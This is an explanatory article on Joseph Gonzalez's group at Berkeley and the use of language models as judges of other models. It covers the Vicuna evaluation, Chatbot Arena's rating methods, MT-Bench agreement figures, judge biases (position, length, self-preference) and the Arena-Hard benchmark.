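# Joseph Gonzalez on the reliability and limits of using language models to evaluate other models

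## How Gonzalez's group came to use GPT-4 as a judge (early 2023)

Joseph E. Gonzalez is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. His group helped make it common practice to have one large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, grade the answers of another. A model in this role, called an LLM judge, reads a question with one or two answers and returns a score or picks the better answer. LLM judges are cheaper and faster than people, so developers can run them on every new version of a model. But a judge's grades are only useful if they match human judgment, and since 2023 Gonzalez and his co-authors have been measuring how often they do.

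Gonzalez came to this subject from systems engineering. On Firebolt's podcast *Professors Joe Hellerstein and Joseph Gonzalez on LLMs*, he described his field as machine learning systems, which includes the software that trains models and serves them to users. RunLLM, a company he co-founded that sells AI for technical support, lists him as its Chief AI Officer, director of Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and an adviser to LMSYS. LMSYS is a research organisation that grew out of a 2023 collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Gonzalez is a senior co-author of the work on the chatbot Vicuna, the question set MT-Bench, the voting website Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard, a later automatic benchmark. RunLLM also credits him with co-founding Chatbot Arena, meaning the research project.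 The project became a company, LMArena (now Arena), in 2025, and published accounts of that change do not list him as a founder. Zhang (2025), in *LMArena*, names Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica.

### A chatbot without a suitable test

Early in 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a model trained on a great deal of text that, in Gonzalez's words, "doesn't really speak, doesn't chat". He told the story that August in a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Vicuña, Gorilla, Chatbot Arena and Socially Beneficial LLMs* (2023). A Stanford team made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA, training it further on example instructions and answers. Gonzalez's students thought they could do better with better data. They collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, cleaned them up, and fine-tuned LLaMA on them using an improved version of the Stanford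 training scripts. They named the new model Vicuna, and training its 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. The students were excited about it but still had to find out how good it was.

The obvious candidates were fixed-answer tests. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, which a program marks. Gonzalez complained that such tests do not measure how a model behaves in a conversation or on a creative task. A few months later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave an example of a difference that a multiple-choice score does not capture. The researchers asked LLaMA and Vicuna an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated, with small variations, that the money supply would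 increase. Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

The same example also shows a weakness of the remedy. In its paragraph on interest rates, Vicuna wrote that rates may go up when a central bank buys bonds, which is wrong because such purchases tend to push rates down. GPT-4, the OpenAI model the researchers used as judge, called the answer "relevant and accurate".

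Older automatic measures were no better suited. BLEU and ROUGE score a text by its overlap with a reference answer, but open-ended requests rarely have one. On another podcast, Latent Space's *In the Arena*, Chiang, then a student in the group, gave the example of an email, which has no ground truth to mark it against. That left human raters, whom Zheng and colleagues regarded as the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly". Raters would also have needed new questions, because the best chatbots could already handle the ones the Alpaca team had used, and people struggled to tell their answers apart.

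### The Vicuna evaluation

Gonzalez remembers the students' idea as "why don't we just ask GPT?" The team announced its results in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) on 30 March, about two weeks after GPT-4's release.

The team began with eight categories of question, including role play, coding, mathematics and Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate from very little information. GPT-4 wrote the questions, using prompts that the team had tuned to make them hard for weaker models. The team selected ten questions per category, 80 in total, and collected answers from five chatbots: LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard. For each question, they put Vicuna's answer and one rival's into a single prompt. GPT-4 then scored each answer out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and explained its scores. For each pairing, the team added up each model's scores over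 the 80 questions to get a total out of 800.

| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The last row is the basis for the claim in the post's title that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The asterisk pointed to a note in which the team called the test "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous evaluation. They also wrote that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths answers, and that the method was not yet rigorous because language models tend to hallucinate (state false things as fact).

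Even if every rating was fair, Vicuna's score of 92% is hard to interpret. LLaMA, which was not built to hold a conversation, still received 74% of Vicuna's total when GPT-4 compared the two, so two models could differ clearly in quality even at 92%. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to ChatGPT's or better on only 45% of the questions. Vicuna's own total also changed with its opponent, from 704 against Alpaca to 638 against ChatGPT. That is a difference of about 0.8 of a point per question for what were presumably the same answers, so the ratings were at least partly relative, and totals from different pairings can't be compared directly. The result against LLaMA and Alpaca looks more reliable, since GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. The group later found that GPT-4 had several biases as a judge, and that the order of the answers had affected the comparison with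 ChatGPT.

### From a check on the judge to Chatbot Arena

Gonzalez told SuperDataScience that once the benchmark was out, his first response was that the group should check whether GPT-4's scores matched a human judge's. They had little money to pay raters, so they decided to build a website where the public would talk to the models and judge them. The site would also replace GPT-4's questions with whatever people wanted to ask, including "the crazy stuff that people might come up with".

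In Chiang's account on Latent Space, the Arena came about less deliberately. The team added other models to its existing demonstration site for Vicuna and noticed that visitors needed a way to compare them. They put two models side by side, and later hid the names, so that the community would decide which was better and the team would not have to argue for its own model. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) gave a more technical reason in *Chatbot Arena*, the launch post of 3 May. They wanted a new approach because the GPT-4 evaluation offered no scalable way to rate many models and add new ones. These accounts are compatible, but only Gonzalez describes the Arena as a test of the LLM judge.

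The procedure has changed little since, judging by the description in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). A visitor types any prompt, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one, calls it a tie, or marks both answers as bad. The names appear only after the vote, so a visitor cannot favour a model for its reputation unless the conversation reveals which model it is. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore used keywords to filter out conversations that name a model or company, though this filter cannot catch a voter who recognises a model by its style.

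Chiang and colleagues asked users to compare two answers instead of scoring them out of ten, because thousands of strangers would never share a grading standard but could each say which answer they preferred. The site drew 4,700 valid votes on nine models in its first week. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, with 77% of the conversations in English.

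In that first week's rankings, Vicuna came first, Alpaca fourth and LLaMA eighth, the same order in which GPT-4 had placed those three. Gonzalez recalled that the group was uncomfortable leading its own table: "No one's gonna believe our leaderboard if Vicuña's up there." The agreement with GPT-4 was encouraging, but it covered only the easy part of the original result. The first table included neither ChatGPT nor Bard, so it could not test the 90% claim.

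### Turning votes into a ranking

Raw win rates make a poor ranking, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents will win more often than one that meets strong ones. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength score. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a - b)))

If the two models are equally strong, the probability that A wins is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference between scores matters, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero and measure the others relative to it. They then find the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, which amounts to a logistic regression of votes on model identities. Since the site shows some pairs more often than others, they weight each vote inversely to the chance of drawing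 its pair, so that the most frequent match-ups don't dominate the result.

The first leaderboard gave Vicuna 1169 points and Alpaca 1008 on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Multiplying a lead by ln(10)/400 converts it into the units of the formula, so Vicuna's 161-point lead becomes a - b = 0.93. Since exp(-0.93) is about 0.39, the formula gives 1/1.39, or about 0.72. Vicuna should therefore win roughly 72 of every 100 comparisons with Alpaca that do not end in a tie.

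Those first ratings came from Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same curve but updates scores one game at a time. After each game, it compares the actual result with the result expected from the ratings, then adjusts both players' ratings by the difference times a constant, K. With a large K, ratings change quickly but fluctuate more.

Gonzalez explained to SuperDataScience why Elo suits chess better than chatbots. Chess is played all over the world, so two players need to be able to update their ratings without consulting everyone else's games. Players also improve or decline, so recent games should count for more. Neither condition applies in the Arena, because the group has all the votes in one place and mostly freezes each model's version. Elo ratings still depend on the order of the votes, even though that order carries no information about a model that never changes. If two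 models start at 1000 points and win one game each, with K at 32, a common value in chess, the winner of the second game finishes about three points ahead, whereas the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal ratings.

In the interview, Gonzalez named Bradley-Terry as the way to solve directly for the scores that Elo approaches gradually. He said such alternatives were "not as cool" and the Elo name had stuck. He also warned listeners to distrust any Elo table in which every model is rated close to 1000, because ratings take time to separate.

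The Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry four months later, in a December update, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). To cope with Elo's instability, the team had been shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and recalculating the ratings each time. This gave steady scores, but the margins of error were too wide. Bradley-Terry barely changed the ranking, and its margins better reflected how many votes each model had. The team counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

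The new method depends on models staying the same, and companies can change the ones they host without notice. The Arena had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When LMSYS separated them, the older version scored 1201 and the newer 1152. That gap implies the older version should win about 57% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. Voters may have preferred the March version. The team also considered that the mix of voters and prompts might have changed over the summer, or that the March version had never been compared with the newer competitors. It put the March version back on the site to collect new votes.

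## MT-Bench: how far a model's verdict matches a person's (2023)

Chatbot Arena's first week of votes gave too little evidence to trust GPT-4 as a judge. Zheng and colleagues ran a fuller test, counting how often people and language models reached the same verdict on the same answers.

The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with ten in each of eight categories: writing, role play, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT), Claude-v1 (an early model from Anthropic), Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions and cast about 3,000 votes in total. Their instructions closely resembled the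 prompt given to the model judge. For a less controlled comparison, the researchers drew 3,000 single-turn votes at random from the Arena's first 30,000.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tests three ways of judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer out of ten. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of models grows, since 6 models make 15 pairs but 50 make 1,225. Single-answer grading avoids this, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

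### What "over 80%" covers

Agreement here is the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The researchers calculated it with and without ties.

| Raters compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench, first turn** | | |
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a human | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer) and a human | 60% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% |
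| **MT-Bench, second turn** | | |
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a human | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer) and a human | 59% | 84% |
| Two humans | 67% | 82% |
| **Chatbot Arena** | | |
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and a voter | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 (pairwise) and a voter | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 (pairwise) and a voter | 53% | 84% |
| **Random guessing** | 33% | 50% |

The paper's headline figure of "over 80%" comes from the right-hand column, which covers only comparisons in which both raters picked a winner. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as ties, so the figure also leaves out every case where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order. On the first turn of MT-Bench, 859 of 1,343 comparisons remained. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the human agreed on only about a third of the other 484. Two humans agreed no more often on the comparisons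 left out of their own figure, so the comparison with human agreement still holds, but 85% overstates how often GPT-4 and a person reach the same verdict.

Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 came within four points of GPT-4's agreement rate, but judge and voter both picked a winner in only about half of their comparisons, compared with 63% of GPT-4's.

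GPT-4 appears to agree with people more often than they agree with each other, partly because of how agreement is measured. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, whereas a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared individual raters with the majority vote. On the first turn, excluding ties, a single human matched the majority 90% of the time, which they treated as the upper limit for GPT-4. GPT-4's 85% is close to that limit but below it.

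The average agreement rate also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of comparisons between closely matched models and on nearly 100% when one model was far stronger. The six models included both LLaMA and GPT-4, so many comparisons were easy. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a model can expect agreement closer to 70%.

### Four weaknesses and the proposed remedies

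To test for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, producing 80 pairs of very similar answers. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% when the researchers changed the assistants' names, so part of its bias was towards the label "Assistant A".

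This test was deliberately hard, as even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA, the order of the answers changed the verdict on only about 1% of questions. Order mattered far more for writing and the humanities than for maths and coding.

The prompt already told the judge to ignore the order of the answers. A shorter prompt without that instruction lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65% to 62.5%, so the instruction seems to do little. The judge's explanations don't reveal the problem. On a question about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 called whichever answer came first more detailed. This makes it less reassuring that, in the same paper, raters who disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its reasoning called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

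The proposed remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Over many comparisons, randomizing the order is cheaper and balances out the bias on average. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive and did not noticeably improve agreement with people.

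To test for verbosity bias, the researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23, and GPT-4 failed on two. Because the test covered only repetition, it doesn't show whether GPT-4 also overrates long answers whose extra material is new but useless. The only remedy Zheng and colleagues offered was a line in the prompt telling the judge to disregard length.

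To test whether models favour their own answers when judging, Gonzalez and his co-authors compared each model's win rate under different judges. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. The researchers concluded that their data could not determine whether self-preference existed. A controlled experiment would need the same answer in two models' styles, but they saw no easy way to change the style without changing the quality, and they proposed no remedy for self-preference.

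**Weak grading of mathematics.** GPT-4 compared LLaMA's and Vicuna's answers to ten maths questions in both orders. In 14 of the 20 verdicts it accepted a wrong answer as correct, though it could sometimes solve the same problem on its own. One problem was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. The two answers were $115 and $295. GPT-4 listed the right subtotals ($100, $90 and $90), but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct. When given the problem separately, it got $280.

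Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6 in 20, though it still sometimes copied a mistake from an answer it was grading. Having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate prompt, then giving it that solution as a reference, worked better and left 3 failures in 20. A reference made this way only helps with problems the judge can solve.

### Gonzalez's account of the biases

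In the August 2023 interview with SuperDataScience, Gonzalez applied these findings to his group's original Vicuna evaluation, which had put the competitor's answer first and Vicuna's second. With the order reversed, he said, "we would've found that we were better than GPT-3.5". His claim is plausible. In the original test, GPT-4 rated Vicuna equal or better on 45% of questions. When Zheng and colleagues later had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5 with Vicuna in both orders, it chose whichever answer came first on about 24% of questions, and a shift of that size could have given Vicuna a majority in the original test.

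But a win with the order reversed would have been just as much due to position bias. Single-answer grading avoids this problem. On MT-Bench's harder questions, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5 an average of 7.94 out of 10 and Vicuna 6.39, so Vicuna was probably the weaker of the two.

Gonzalez also said that GPT-4 and people both prefer longer answers. He found this surprising, since someone who asks a question usually wants a short answer. If a model judge and people share this bias, their votes can match closely while both reward padding, so measuring agreement will not expose the bias.

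Gonzalez went further than the paper on self-preference, saying flatly that GPT-4 "prefers itself", although his own group had found the evidence inconclusive two months earlier. By analogy, he said he enjoys rereading his own papers more than reading someone else's on much the same thing. The interviewer asked whether the group hid from GPT-4 which answers were its own. Gonzalez said it did, but that GPT-4 preferred "its own writing", which hiding the names would not disguise.

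A preference for GPT-4's style could also benefit other models. Many open models of the time were trained on ChatGPT or GPT-4 conversations, and Gonzalez thought this brought their style closer to GPT-4's. He suggested that Meta's new Llama 2 might have scored below his expectations partly because it had not been trained this way. A result in the MT-Bench paper fits his suggestion. Fine-tuning a small LLaMA model on only 3,000 conversations, selected from those with several GPT-4 replies, raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, nearly the 6.00 of a version trained on the full dataset. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The researchers concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 scores highly. They added that people may like that style too, so the result does not prove that the judge was wrong.

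The interviewer objected that Llama 2 was also doing poorly in the Arena, where people vote. Gonzalez attributed this to voters marking down models that decline to answer. Google's PaLM, he said, would lose to Dolly, "a really bad model", because Dolly answered everything, correctly or not, while PaLM would say that it did not know or had no opinion. He thought developers should aim for more of this restraint, and that the benchmarks failed to reward it. He suggested prompting voters to consider whether a model should have declined. A model judge that matched Arena votes perfectly would also mark down models for declining when they should.

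### Why the direction of the errors matters

An agreement rate does not show whether a judge's errors cancel out. In an invented example, people prefer model A to model B in 55 of 100 comparisons, and a judge disagrees with them on 20.

- If the errors are spread evenly, the judge gets one in five wrong on each side. It takes 11 wins from A and gives it 9 of B's, which leaves A with 53. A still leads.
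- If all 20 errors go against A, it drops to 35 and B wins easily.

Both judges agree with people 80% of the time. More generally, if people prefer A in a share p of comparisons and the judge errs at random at a rate e, then

A's share under the judge = p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e

As long as e is below one half, the better model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks, so the test here needs almost three times as many questions to reach the same statistical confidence. Extra questions do not correct a systematic bias, and they make a wrong ranking look more certain.

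### Position bias in 2026

Position bias persists, at least in small and older models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models compared answers to 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer shown first in most of its verdicts on 21 of the questions (72%). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (59%), which could be chance.

A larger study from September 2026 found a stronger effect. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. When they swapped the order of the answers, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Ordinary inconsistency cannot explain a rate that high. If a judge has a real preference and picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, then

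P(verdict reverses) = 2p(1 - p)

which is never more than one half. Gemma reversed on 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have been following position instead of content.

The 2023 remedy is still in use. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged every pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. But Awuni and colleagues point out that when a verdict reverses, the tie discards any real preference the judge had. With a judge like Gemma, most pairs would end up as ties. None of these studies measured how much order affects the strongest judges of late 2026.

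### Self-preference in 2026

Evidence on self-preference is now much better than in 2023, and it includes recent models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem that had stopped the MT-Bench team by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. The researchers took the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. An answer that the others ranked fourth on average and its own model ranked second would score +2.

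All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased at 2.94 places, compared with 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. A simple win rate would have been misleading, because Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the panel also ranked Opus first. The smallest Qwen model beat its competitors only 18.8% of the time in its own rankings, but still placed itself higher than the other judges did.

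Revealing the authors' names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, which supports Gonzalez's view that judges respond to the writing and not to the name. An answer twice as long still ranked 1.31 places higher, though some of the longer answers may have deserved it. The main gap in the study is that the doctors' review is incomplete, so the study shows that judges rate their own answers more highly than other models do, but not which ratings are right.

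Judges also favor other models from their own family. No judge in the study by Awuni and colleagues graded its own answers, but each family's judge gave that family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did, with an average of 6.7. A shift of that size would erase A's lead of 55 to 45 in the illustration. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on the same answers.

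They also tested whether familiar style could explain the family effect. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, and by this measure, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per word as text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Familiar style may therefore explain much of the effect, although they caution that the figure does not establish a cause.

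More capable judges do not seem to be fairer. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. But the size of the effect varies a good deal with the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models score stories and found they favoured their own family only slightly.

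Determining whether a judge is wrong to favour its own work requires an independent human standard, which the medical study does not yet have. The research group Epoch AI has one for its everyday tasks. It grades models by the standard it applies to employees, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. On one design task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer had made a clean, simple one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on such tasks, and none met the employee standard.

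## Arena-Hard: an automatic judge checked against human rankings (2024 to 2025)

The MT-Bench study tested whether a judge agrees with a person about a pair of answers. But a developer usually needs to know whether one model is better than another, and how certain that is. In 2024 Gonzalez and his co-authors therefore began to test whole benchmarks, comparing the ranking a judge produces with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's voters.

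They did this with a new benchmark, Arena-Hard, which they announced in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Li, Chiang and colleagues published the full paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (2025), at a machine learning conference. The paper calls the procedure that picks the questions BenchBuilder.

### Picking 500 prompts

BenchBuilder started from 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into the Arena, many of them trivial or vague. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm used these lists to group the prompts into more than 4,000 topics. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then scored each prompt out of seven, with one point each for specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.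 Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs averaged high scores, while "Design Styles and Influences" scored near the bottom. The team kept 250 topics that averaged at least six points and drew two prompts at random from each.

To test whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers took 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4-Turbo compare GPT-4's answers with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 won more often as the score rose, so high-scoring prompts better separate a strong model from a weaker one. GPT models had chosen the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, which could have skewed the results in GPT-4's favour. But the same trend appeared between two Claude models and between two Mistral models, so bias towards GPT models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. LMSYS accepted that the prompt selection could still carry some bias.

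The selection also makes the benchmark less like the Arena. Most of the 500 prompts are well-defined technical problems, whereas the Arena's ranking reflects whatever people chose to ask.

### From verdicts to scores

Arena-Hard compares every model's answers with those of one baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt, then gives one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", so that a large loss counts more than a narrow one. It judges each pair in both orders to offset position bias. Each model needs 1,000 verdicts, however many others are already on the list.

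The team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts and converted each language model's estimated strength into an expected win rate against the baseline, which scores 50. They estimated the margin of error by bootstrapping, in which they 100 times redrew the verdicts at random, with repeats allowed, and refitted the scores. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds 95% of the results.

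Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4, with an interval from 57.1 to 62.8. The smaller Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8, with an interval from 44.7 to 49.0. The benchmark separates these two models because their intervals do not overlap. The intervals for Claude 3 Haiku (38.7 to 44.0) and Llama 3 70B (38.6 to 43.5) overlap, so the benchmark does not separate them.

These intervals reflect only random sampling variation. If GPT-4-Turbo consistently overrates some kind of answer, that error carries over into all 100 bootstrap samples.

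### Separability and agreement

Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement, at the level of a benchmark, is stricter than the simple share of matching verdicts in the MT-Bench study. It counts only the pairs that the Arena itself can separate:

agreement = (pairs in the Arena's order - pairs in the opposite order) / (pairs the Arena separates)

A pair that the benchmark cannot separate adds nothing to the numerator, and a pair that it confidently ranks in the wrong order subtracts one. The result ranges from -1 to 1. LMSYS calculated both measures, along with Spearman correlation, the usual way to compare two rankings, for 20 leading models of April 2024. AlpacaEval 2.0 is another benchmark with an LLM judge, in a version that corrects for answer length.

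| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the Arena | 91.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with the Arena | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $25 |

The three benchmarks correlate almost equally well with human rankings, but correlation is calculated as if every difference in score were real, even one well within the margin of error. The 20 models ranged from GPT-4-Turbo down to Llama 2, so a benchmark that gets the broad order right will correlate highly even if it is useless for choosing between models close in rank.

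The two new measures also show that MT-Bench's main failure was that it could not separate most pairs of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, of which MT-Bench separated about 43 and the Arena about 163. If MT-Bench had put all 43 in the Arena's order, its agreement would be 43/163, or 26%, almost exactly what LMSYS reported. So when MT-Bench did separate two models, it hardly ever put them in the wrong order.

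Arena-Hard's 89.1% agreement is a net 145 pairs out of 163, so by the same arithmetic it reversed at most nine. The paper's figures lead to the same conclusion. Arena-Hard has 90.8% agreement and costs $20 per model, while MT-Bench has a correlation of 89.9% but an agreement of 22.6%. Even so, the abstract by Li and colleagues leads with a 98.6% correlation rather than the measure the group had designed to replace correlation.

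Arena-Hard separated slightly more pairs of models than the Arena did (87.4% against 85.8%), using 1,000 verdicts per model where the Arena had over 10,000 votes. Its confidence intervals are narrower because one judge is more consistent than a crowd of strangers. But they show how precisely it measures that judge's preferences, so they aren't evidence that it measures human preference more precisely than human votes do.

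High separability is useful only if the benchmark's confidence is justified. LMSYS therefore also used each benchmark to estimate the probability that one model would rank above another in the Arena. The Brier score is the average squared gap between these probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better and confident errors add the most. Arena-Hard scored 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. MT-Bench did better than AlpacaEval because its predictions were uncertain rather than confidently wrong. A random sample of 20,000 Arena votes scored 0.08, so on this test GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, which cost about $500 ($25 for each of the 20 models), predicted the full ranking about as well as 20,000 human votes.

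### Other judges

The results depend on the judge as well as the prompts. When the team replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, agreement with the Arena dropped from 89.1% to 66.7% and correlation from 94.2% to 77.0%. Reading the verdicts, they found that Claude rarely rated one answer much better than another and tended to be lenient about small errors in code and mathematics, even ones that ruined the final result.

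The change of judge was also a rough check on self-preference:

| Model | Score under GPT-4-Turbo | Score under Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | 78.0 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9 | 30.6 |
| Yi-34B | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| Starling-7B | 23.0 | 45.0 |

With Claude as the judge, Claude models gained 11 to 17 points, which could reflect favouritism, but Yi and Starling, which have no connection to Anthropic, gained more than 20. Leniency explains part of that, since a judge that avoids harsh verdicts pulls every score towards 50. It can't explain why Opus moved further above 50, or why Sonnet and Haiku crossed it. Claude may have favoured models from its own family, or it may have rated the baseline low. The baseline was an older GPT-4, and its close relative from June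 2023 also lost ground. Because there is only one baseline, the judge's rating of that model affects everyone's score. These numbers support only what LMSYS called "potential" self-preference.

Li and colleagues also tried combining the verdicts of several judges, so that no single model family's preferences would decide the ranking. This helps when the judges are about equally good and make different mistakes, but it can hurt when one is much worse. A plain average of the two columns above would put Yi-34B (34.9) just ahead of the June 2023 GPT-4 (34.3), even though GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, had scored that GPT-4 15 points higher than Yi-34B. Because Claude's ranking matched the Arena so poorly, the average is probably worse than GPT-4-Turbo's ranking alone.

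### Style control

The April 2024 tests also tested verbosity bias more cleanly. LMSYS told GPT-3.5 to explain things in as much detail as possible, which lengthened its average answer from 328 to 421 tokens (word fragments). Its score rose from 23.2 to 29.9 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and from 28.0 to 40.8 with Claude. An instruction to be chatty added 33 tokens and less than one point. The model knew no more than before, but the test doesn't show whether the judges were rewarding presentation or the extra detail was useful.

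Later that year the Arena team introduced a statistical correction for the human votes, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* The Arena-Hard paper credits it to Tianle Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, not to Gonzalez. The idea is to treat style as if it were an extra competitor. The usual Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the strengths a and b of the two models, and style control adds terms for how the two answers look:

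P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a - b + g1·z1 + g2·z2 + g3·z3 + g4·z4)))

The z terms are differences between the answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, before a final rescaling,

z = (length of A - length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression then estimates the strengths, a and b, and the style weights, g, from the same votes, so a and b measure each model's strength when the two answers look alike.

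Length mattered most by far, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the regression measured length differences in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time between equally strong models. Lists had a larger weight (0.111) when the team left length out of the regression, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

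The correction did not change which model ranked first, but it moved several others. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts.

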